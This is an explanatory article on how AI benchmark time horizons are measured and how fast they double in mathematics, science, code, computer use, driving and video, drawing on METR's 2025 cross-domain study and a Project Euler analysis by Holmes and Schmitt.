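# How fast AI benchmark performance doubles in mathematics, science and code, and why the rates differ

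## What it means for benchmark performance to double

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually by the share a model gets right. Since 2025 many researchers have also reported progress as a doubling time, which is the calendar time it takes for the length of task that the best models can complete to double. A task's length is the time a human takes to do it, so a job that takes a skilled programmer two hours is a two-hour task, however quickly a model finishes it. Published doubling times range from a little over two months to about seven months, depending on the kind of task and on who timed the humans.

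Five benchmarks come up again and again in this work. The times in the right-hand column are rough.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Time it takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve short-answer problems from American secondary-school mathematics competitions | A few minutes |
| AIME | Solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | About 12 minutes (the exam allows three hours for 15 problems) |
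| GPQA Diamond | Answer multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote at graduate level and that a web search does not easily settle | Roughly half an hour |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs that solve recent problems from competitive-programming sites and pass hidden tests | A few minutes to an hour or more |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real reported issue in a large open-source software project so that the project's tests pass | Mostly under an hour for an engineer who knows the code |

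### Why a percentage has no doubling time

A benchmark score given as a percentage cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 60% cannot double its score. A model that scores 98% can gain at most two points, however much its ability improves. When the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, a condition called saturation.

The score also depends on the mix of questions. Removing the ten hardest questions from an exam raises everyone's percentage without changing what they know. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes this point about student exams, then applies it to AI. Benchmark builders often pick questions because current models fail them, so a score of 40% on one benchmark is hard to compare with 40% on another.

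A model whose score rises from 40% to 80% gives twice as many correct answers, but this does not mean it has twice the ability. The percentage alone does not show how much the model improved, because that depends on how much harder the newly solved questions were than the old ones. If they were only slightly harder, a small improvement could have been enough to solve them all at once. If they were much harder, the same 40-point gain might reflect years of progress.

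### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale without a ceiling, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most of them work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model a stated chance of success. That chance is 50% unless otherwise specified.

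Getting to that number takes three steps. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks. They run the model on the same tasks, several times each, and record success or failure. Then they fit this curve:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a given task, t is the time the task takes a person (the human baseline), and h is the model's time horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit takes t from the human timings and finds the h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most likely.

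The horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, because when a task's human time t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, leaving σ(0), which is one half. Changing the base of the logarithm rescales β but does not affect h. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses base 2 for human time, which is convenient because one unit is then one doubling of task length.

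Each time the task length doubles, the model's odds of success fall by a factor of e^β, where β is the slope, and this factor is two when β is about 0.69. A model with this slope and a one-hour horizon has even odds on one-hour tasks, odds of two to one (67%) on half-hour tasks, four to one (80%) on quarter-hour tasks and one to two (33%) on two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, comes close to this pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites a horizon for it of about one hour at 50% success and around 15 minutes at 80%. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

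A high slope means that task length strongly predicts failure. When the slope is near zero, length predicts hardly anything, and the time horizon loses most of its meaning, though it can still be calculated. This can happen in practice. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the time horizon, considers price a decent proxy for engineer-hours and has no explanation for the result.

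One simple explanation for why longer tasks are harder is that a model runs a constant risk of an irrecoverable mistake per unit of work, so its chance of success decays exponentially with task length. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested this idea on 50 computational mathematics problems and found moderate support for it. They also fitted the logistic curve above to the same problems, using the five fastest recorded human solvers as the baseline. Under a constant risk, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a wider gap on software tasks, so success there falls off more gradually than a constant risk implies. The logistic curve can fit this wider gap because its slope is adjustable.

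A numerical example based on the curve shows the problem with percentages. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person one hour and the slope stays at 0.69 as models improve.

| Model's time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 89% |
| 16 hours | 94% |
| 32 hours | 97% |

The horizon doubles in every row, but the score rises by 17 points, then 13, 9, 5 and 3. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that progress was slowing to a stop. On this benchmark, going from 40% to 80% takes a horizon six times as long, or about 2.6 doublings. If the slope were twice as steep, the same gain would take a horizon only 2.4 times as long.

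When a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over doublings in length (as many between four and eight minutes as between eight and sixteen, and so on), each doubling of the horizon adds about the same number of points until the model nears the longest tasks. A steady rise in score and an exponential rise in horizon can therefore describe the same progress. The horizon is measured in human time, so doubling it does not mean doubling intelligence.

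Exam designers use a related tool, item response theory, which places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. It normally estimates difficulty from right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take, so their result is in minutes and hours, whereas an ordinary ability score has no natural unit.

### From horizons to a doubling time

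Given two horizons, h1 and a later h2, with a calendar interval Δt between them, the doubling time T is

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(h2/h1)

If the best horizon grows from h1 to h2, it has doubled ln(h2/h1)/ln 2 times, and the doubling time is the interval divided by that number. For example, a horizon that goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in 12 months has doubled three times (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), so the doubling time is 4 months.

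An estimate from only two models is unreliable, so researchers normally use every frontier model, meaning every model that scored higher than all earlier ones. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these models' horizons plotted against their release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time is constant only if the points follow a straight line. If growth is speeding up or slowing down, the doubling time changes from year to year, and any single figure is an average over the period chosen.

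If the human timings are all too long by a factor of three, both horizons are three times too long and the ratio h2/h1 is unaffected. Errors that differ between short and long tasks change the ratio, and much of the argument over competing doubling times is about these errors.

### The first measurement

Kwa and colleagues first published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025, and its current version covers 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take from 1 minute to 30 hours. Another seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The team wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. It included them because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do nothing longer and would otherwise have had no measurable horizon. One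 of these short tasks is to identify which of four files is likely to contain a password. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator thirty times faster.

The baselines come from more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and each task's baseline is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 21 HCAST tasks, the team had to estimate the time itself. Each model made about eight attempts at each task inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps. Because results on similar tasks tend to be correlated, the fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

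The trend covers twelve frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds and o3 one of about 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in about 74 months, so the formula above gives 6.3 months per doubling. The line through all the models gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The two estimates differ because o3 is above the line, which may mean that growth sped up in 2024, though the team had few models to judge by. METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time for the whole period with a larger set of tasks and got 196 days.

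At 80% success the horizons were much shorter, but they doubled every 204 days, which is nearly the same rate. This is one reason the team trusted the trend more than any single model's horizon. Another is that an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks moves all the models' horizons in the same direction. The trend also matters far more for forecasting. The team gave the example of o1, an earlier OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons doubled every 218 days, an AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long instead, the date would be 4.8 years later.

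In the same paper, the doubling time depended on the benchmark. The horizon doubled in around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Annotators had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer familiar with the code, and their guesses for the easiest fixes were too low compared with the times of the paper's own contractors. This lowers the measured horizons of weak models and makes later progress look faster than it was.

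### What a time horizon does not measure

A model's "two-hour time horizon" refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still counts as one-hour tasks, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

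A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegating work. Epoch AI extended the fitted curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99% success and got a horizon of under a minute, though the fit has so little data at that extreme that the figure is only illustrative.

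The horizon applies to the kind of task on which researchers measured it, so it doesn't measure the share of a job that a model can do. Those tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike the work in most jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of email. Nearly every message takes a person less than an hour to write, but a model often lacks the earlier conversation, the writer's calendar or information about what the writer wants.

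How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower overall. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer gets done in a day than to what an experienced employee does.

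For the same reasons, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can delegate to a model. Even if the model needs help half as often, METR expects it to fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human labour to fix.

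## METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks

The tasks behind the original seven-month doubling time all came from software engineering or research. Progress could be quite different in other kinds of work, since AI is often far better at one activity than at a similar one. For example, computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) tests whether time horizons also grow exponentially in mathematics, science questions, computer use, robotics, video and driving.

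### Choosing the benchmarks

METR did hardly any new testing. It looked for existing benchmarks that allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take people and that had public scores for many leading models. Nine met both conditions. Five of them were MATH, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and Mock AIME, which consists of practice papers in the style of the AIME. The other four were:

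- OSWorld, in which a model carries out simple tasks on a desktop computer
- RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm
- Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos
- records of how far Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drives before a person has to take over

METR used WebArena, in which a model carries out tasks on websites, as a second source on computer use. It also plotted its own suite of software and research tasks for comparison.

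The human times vary in quality, from expert annotations to one person's rule of thumb, so METR considers each benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern.

Where data on human success rates existed, METR also changed how it defined a task's length. The original paper averaged only the successful attempts, which makes a task that most people fail look no harder than one that everybody finishes in the same time. The 2025 study instead estimated the total time people would spend trying the task one after another until somebody succeeded, by dividing the time by the success rate. People succeed on OSWorld about 72% of the time, so the adjustment made every task about 1.4 times as long. Epoch AI gives a median human time of 112 seconds for OSWorld tasks, which becomes roughly two and a half minutes after the adjustment.

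METR applied the adjustment to OSWorld, MATH and AIME, but not to its own suite, because many of the people who failed tasks in that suite lacked the relevant expertise or did not try hard, and those reasons do not apply to a model. METR acknowledges that this difference may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

### From a score to a horizon

The study uses the logistic curve from the original paper with one addition. On a multiple-choice test a model gets some answers right by luck, so METR added a chance-accuracy term, c, for the score that guessing alone would earn:

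p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The chance of guessing correctly, c, is 1/4 when a question has four options. It is zero when a model has to write its own answer, and 1/1000 on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers. As questions get longer, the predicted score falls towards c instead of zero. When a four-choice question is as long as the model's horizon, the predicted score is 62.5%, because the model solves half of such questions and guesses a quarter of the others correctly.

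The original paper had a result for every model on every task. Public leaderboards often give only one percentage per model, which is not enough to determine both the horizon h and the slope β. METR dealt with this in two ways, depending on how detailed the scores were.

Some leaderboards, such as LiveCodeBench, report separate scores by task difficulty. For these, METR estimated the horizon h and slope β that make the observed scores most likely. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems that take a person 8 minutes and 50% of problems that take 40 minutes. Its horizon is 40 minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its odds of success fall from 9:1 to 1:1 over 2.3 doublings in task length, which gives a slope of about 0.95.

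When only an overall score was available, METR assumed the curve had a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own suite. It then found the horizon at which the curve's average prediction across all the tasks equaled the model's actual score. Only one horizon fits, because a longer horizon always raises that average.

The assumed slope can be wrong. The model in the LiveCodeBench example would solve about 72% of 20-minute problems. If a third of the benchmark's problems took 8 minutes, a third 20 and a third 40, the model would score 71% overall. Someone who knew only that score and assumed a slope of 0.6 would calculate a horizon of 55 minutes instead of 40. METR warns that such errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. The first future experiment it lists is to get results for individual tasks on OSWorld, WebArena, MATH and RLBench.

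Fitting the slope also shows whether a horizon is meaningful. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6.

### An invented example

Suppose a test consists of four-choice questions that each take a person 30 minutes. The best model scores 50%, and 18 months later the best model scores 85%. If the earlier model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores s + (1 − s)/4. Setting this equal to 50% gives s = 33%. The same calculation gives 80% for the later model.

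| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the test | 50% | 85% |
| Success rate once guessing is removed | 33% | 80% |
| Odds of success | 1 to 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Horizon, if β = 0.6 | 13 minutes | 149 minutes |

The odds have grown by a factor of eight. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by e^0.6, so the horizon doubled ln 8 / 0.6, or about 3.5, times in 18 months. That is a doubling time of about 5.2 months. Without the correction for guessing, the odds would grow only from 1:1 to about 5.7:1, and the doubling time would be 6.2 months.

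The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the slope. If the true slope were 0.3, the same two scores would represent about 7 doublings, one every 2.6 months, whereas a slope of 1.2 would give a doubling time of 10.4 months. The slope can't be determined from questions that are all the same length.

The later model's horizon of 149 minutes is also five times as long as the longest question on the test, so it is an extrapolation from the assumed slope. METR notes that many of the horizons in its study are extrapolations. For example, MATH problems take people a few minutes, but the best models had horizons of 50 minutes or more.

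### Reading the doubling time

For each benchmark, METR kept only the frontier models and fitted a linear spline to their horizons. A linear spline is a chain of straight segments, so the growth rate can change where two segments meet. The original paper fitted a single straight line, which assumes a constant growth rate.

METR calculated each benchmark's doubling time from the part of the spline that falls within the range of the benchmark's task lengths. It took the time the spline needed to rise from the length of the shortest tasks (the 2nd percentile) to that of the longest (the 98th percentile) and divided it by the number of doublings between those lengths. For example, if a benchmark's tasks run from 5 to 80 minutes, which is four doublings, and the spline took a year to cover that range, the doubling time is three months. Where the models' horizons covered only part of the range,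 METR used that part. The doubling times therefore depend less on extrapolation than the latest horizons do.

The results also depend on which models appear on a leaderboard. The earliest entry in the LiveCodeBench data is Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic. METR thinks that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model of the same generation, would plausibly have done much better. Including it would have raised the start of the curve and made later growth look slower. The SWE-bench Verified data omit o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's strongest models of the period, so the end of that curve may be too low.

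### The results

METR plotted the results for individual benchmarks as curves but gave most of its numbers for groups of benchmarks, so several rows of this table share a range. The horizons are for the best models in the first half of 2025.

| Benchmark | Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
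| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | 50–200 minutes | About 3 months |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 30–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| OSWorld and WebArena | Computer use | 40–100 times shorter than in the rows above | Similar to the rows above |
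| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Not stated in the text | About 20 months |
| Video-MME | Video | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The study's summary gives horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes for software and reasoning, while its conclusion gives 30 to over 200 minutes for coding, contest mathematics and question answering. METR does not discuss the RLBench result separately in the text.

METR's main finding is that its own suite is in the middle of the range. A horizon of about 100 minutes that doubles roughly every four months is typical for mathematics, science and code, so the original trend probably did not result from METR's choice of software tasks.

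The range of 2 to 6 months is wide, since a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. Poor estimates of how long tasks take humans can shift a result within this range, as Kwa and colleagues suspected of their own figure for SWE-bench Verified. Because the data are so noisy, the study is decent evidence that horizons in all these domains were growing exponentially at rates of the same order, but much weaker evidence that contest mathematics was improving faster than science or code.

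The gap between Mock AIME and Tesla's driving software is too large to dismiss in the same way. The Mock AIME horizon doubles every three months, so it grows about a hundredfold in the 20 months the driving horizon takes to double once.

### Computer use

On OSWorld and WebArena, the best models had horizons of only a minute or two. The low horizon on OSWorld does not depend much on the assumed slope, because the best systems' scores were not far from 50%. Epoch AI put them at a little over 40% in 2025, compared with about 73% for people. If every task took the adjusted median of two and a half minutes, a score of 40% would give a horizon of about 1.6 minutes at a slope of 0.6, about 1 minute at half that slope, and about 2 minutes at double. All three are far below the 100-minute horizon on the software tasks.

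Computer use, however, had a growth rate similar to that of the other domains, and METR describes it as about two years behind them. That lag is consistent with the 50-fold gap, which equals 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

One possible reason for the gap is that models had poor tools for operating a computer. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The model had often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. If poor tools were the whole explanation, better mouse control could close much of the gap without better planning or reasoning. METR doubts that poor tools explain the results on WebArena, where models did badly even though they can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

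METR is also less sure of the growth rate for OSWorld than for the other benchmarks. OSWorld's leaderboard gives only overall scores, so METR had to assume the slope, and any error in it changes the doubling time in direct proportion. METR calls OSWorld its only domain with a short horizon, so it could not tell whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

### Self-driving

Tesla's driving software has no benchmark score, so METR used the average distance between disengagements, when the software stops driving and a person takes over. The figures come from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few miles in the city or on the highway and gave the two kinds of driving equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway, and it counted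 an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task.

If the risk of a disengagement is constant and the average time between them is k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is 50% when t is k · ln 2, so the horizon is about 0.69 times the average. A car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

The horizon doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. Mistakes in the assumed speeds would hardly affect this rate, since they make early and late horizons wrong by the same factor. Changes in how people use the software would matter more, and METR points out that owners may switch FSD on only where they know it works. If they came to trust newer versions on harder roads, the software would have improved more than the records show.

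METR considers it a bigger problem that Tesla is probably far behind Waymo, which runs driverless taxis but does not publish the data the method needs. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR could not tell how to interpret the claim. The 20-month figure therefore describes one company's product, while the other rows of the table follow the best model from any developer. FSD is also a specialised driving system, so its slow progress is weak evidence about how fast general-purpose language models improve, though it does show that exponential growth in a horizon can be slow.

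### Why video has no time horizon

Video-MME was poorly suited to estimating a time horizon because models do almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Its videos range from under two minutes to an hour, and the leaderboard lists separate scores for short, medium and long ones. METR treated the length of the video as the length of the task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Its odds of answering correctly fell by a factor of about 2.2 over at least four doublings in length, or at most about 1.2 per doubling. Extending the trend, METR estimated that the score would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. A horizon of that length would mean very little, since nobody had tested the model on such long videos.

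Video length is also a poor measure of human effort, because a person who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer to a question about it in a few minutes.

METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length on difficulty. If a question depends on 20 seconds of an hour-long film, the other 59 minutes might add little difficulty. CG-Bench, another video benchmark, marks the segments that each question requires, so METR ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions and compared its success rate with the total length of those segments. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so the effect is very small and may not exist.

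Video length also barely affects scores on LVBench. On LongVideoBench, whose videos run from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's score drops by only 10% from the shortest group to the longest, and models usually do worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

METR's explanation is that a longer programming task has more steps, each of which is another chance to fail, while a longer video does not require more steps. A question about a video may refer to several moments in it, but the number of moments does not grow in proportion to the running time. METR recommends reporting plain percentages in such cases. It also left out a few models on GPQA Diamond whose success hardly depended on task length.

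The study's conclusion that horizons grow exponentially applies only to benchmarks where a horizon exists, because METR left out those on which it found that longer tasks are barely harder for models. For benchmarks with only overall scores, such as OSWorld, METR could not check this and assumed that length matters as much as on its own suite. Video models may have improved just as quickly as the others, but doubling times cannot measure their progress.

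### METR's conclusion

METR concluded that progress was exponential or slightly faster in every domain where it could measure a horizon, with no clear signs of slowing in any of them. Horizons and growth rates varied widely. METR expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and cited researcher Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years.

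METR also cautiously forecast that in domains where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes in 2025, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years. Starting from two minutes, a doubling time of six months gives ten doublings in five years and a horizon of 34 hours, or about four working days. A doubling time of five months gives more than three working weeks, while the 20-month doubling time of Tesla's software gives only 16 minutes. The forecast therefore depends on horizons in these domains growing as fast as those in mathematics and code, and the only evidence for this came from computer use.

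METR added that benchmark tasks are probably easier for models than real work in the same field, and that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Either could mean the typical domain is improving more slowly than these nine.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole comparison with later models. METR's page of current time horizons still cites the 2025 result, summarizing it as similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons, but all the new measurements on the page come from software tasks. In January 2026 METR prioritized evaluations that could measure stronger models, because its suite contained few tasks that the latest models could not do. Its more recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns capabilities that matter for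 AI research and development.

The horizons from 2025 are out of date. The best models then had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's software tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 2025 growth rates don't show whether the other domains kept pace.

Holmes and Schmitt later applied the method to computational mathematics problems and concluded that a horizon summarises results on one particular benchmark. It depends on which people supply the human times, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model, so they advise against treating it as a fixed property of the model. On this view, a 100-minute horizon in mathematics need not represent the same level of ability as a 100-minute horizon in programming.

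*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzes METR's software data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty for the models hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution when comparing growth rates at different horizon lengths. If computer use followed the same pattern, a horizon that started at two minutes could double several times with little real improvement. A four-month doubling time there would then represent less progress than the same doubling time on tasks of an hour or more. The finding comes from software alone, so it may not apply to other domains.

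Two further studies from 2026 measure horizons, or something close to them, under different conditions. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the horizon doubled roughly every year for models that answer without writing out any reasoning. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* uses thousands of workers' ratings of AI responses to labour-market tasks. It counts a rating of 7 or more as a success and relates each model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's duration. This resembles METR's approach, but people judge the quality of the work, whereas most of the nine benchmarks score answers automatically.

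## Mathematics: from contest problems to research problems

Contest mathematics had one of the shortest doubling times in METR's 2025 comparison, at about three months on Mock AIME. Contests can no longer show whether that pace continued, because the best models now solve nearly everything in them. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, and reached the gold-medal threshold of 35 points out of 42. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that OpenAI's model later achieved that score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but the website is anonymous, so the figure needs some caution. The same site gives 44.6% for the strongest open model, so olympiads may still distinguish between weaker models.

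AI reached this level within a few years. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a test of basic word problems from about 2021, on which an OpenAI system scored 55% and children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes high-school mathematics as still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant for top human experts. Researchers who want to measure further progress therefore need harder problems, preferably with data on how long people take to solve them.

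### Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt found such times on Project Euler, a website that publishes computational puzzles on a fixed schedule. Each puzzle has a single numerical answer, and finding it usually takes both a mathematical idea and a program to do the calculation. The site records how long after publication each registered user first submits the right answer.

The AI results came from MathArena, a project that runs models on recent mathematics problems. They cover 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations at 50 problems, which the project published between May 2025 and April 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside a scaffold that lets it break up the problem or retry. Holmes and Schmitt dropped one configuration because MathArena had tried it only on problems that other models had failed, which left 25.

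The human baseline is the geometric mean of the five fastest times on each problem. Slower times are hard to interpret, since someone who submits an answer two days after a problem is published may have started working on it that morning. By this baseline, a typical problem takes about 26 minutes.

They then fitted the same logistic curve as METR. Seven models without special scaffolds set a new record for the 50% horizon when they came out:

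| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 5.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 41 minutes | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1.8 hours | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.4 hours | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 4.3 hours | 1.4 hours |

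Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came third overall, with a horizon of 2.6 hours. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the seven record horizons gives a doubling time of about 75 days.

For the three strongest models, the 50% horizon is two to just over three times as long as the 80% horizon, which implies slopes of roughly 0.8 to 1.4. These slopes are steeper than those on Kwa and colleagues' software tasks, so human time predicts failure more sharply here, and a horizon is a reasonable summary of the results.

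### How firm the 75 days are

Holmes and Schmitt call the figure a compact descriptive statistic, not a law of progress. One reason is that it depends on only seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only 15% of its attempts, and its horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 minutes. It is also well below the line through the other six models, which give a doubling time of about 90 days without it. The data also span less than a year, so they cannot show whether growth was faster than before.

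Only three or four of the 50 problems took the fastest people longer than the best models' 50% horizons, so those horizons are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours. The 80% horizons rest on many more problems, and for the same seven models they doubled about every 80 days, so the fast growth is unlikely to come only from extrapolation at the longest problem lengths.

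The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. These are the fastest solvers on a site that attracts enthusiasts, and slower solvers would make every task longer. Holmes and Schmitt recalculated the horizons with other cut-offs:

| Human baseline | Typical problem | GPT-5.4's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest solver | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 37 minutes | 7.2 hours |
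| Fastest 20 | 63 minutes | 17.9 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.3 hours | 107 hours |

A slower baseline lengthens some problems by a larger factor than others. Going from the fastest 5 to the fastest 50 makes the typical problem about 8 times as long and GPT-5.4's horizon 25 times as long. Strong and weak models' horizons may lengthen by different factors, which would also change the doubling time. The paper gives these alternative horizons only for the three strongest models, so how much the trend would change is unknown.

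The clock is imperfect because it starts when the site publishes a problem, whether or not anyone is working on it. Some of the fastest solvers may also have used AI, especially on the newer problems. That would shorten the human times on the problems that only the latest models attempted, and make growth look slower than it was.

A growing horizon on Project Euler could partly reflect better programming, and the data are not enough to separate programming skill from mathematical skill. Holmes and Schmitt give the example of a puzzle on which a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model is faster overall but slower at the mathematics.

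GPT-5's horizon was 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours inside a scaffold built for these puzzles. At 75 days per doubling, that gain equals more than three months of progress, though MathArena ran the two versions under different conditions and the scaffold could check candidate answers. The 75-day trend excludes scaffolded versions.

A doubling time of roughly two and a half to three months is therefore a fair description of one year on one benchmark. It is close to the 2025 result for Mock AIME, and it is too uncertain to show that progress in mathematics sped up afterwards. The problem set may not settle this question either, because if the trend had continued, the best horizon would have reached almost a day by September 2026, which is longer than nearly all of the 50 problems take.

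### Search effort and reliability

Holmes and Schmitt's main purpose was to test an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. People, he suggested, are good at ruling out unpromising routes to a proof. A machine may search faster, but its search time should grow much more steeply as proofs get longer. They wrote the relationship as

machine effort = a · (human time)^b

An exponent b above 1 would support Gowers, because machine effort would then grow faster than human time. The researchers measured effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. For each problem, they divided all the tokens a model used by its number of correct answers. The total includes failed attempts, which matters because the median failure used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median success.

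The exponent was below 1 in 20 of the 25 fits, meaning that token use grew more slowly than human time. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. The other five fits were all for models inside scaffolds, and one of them used just four problems.

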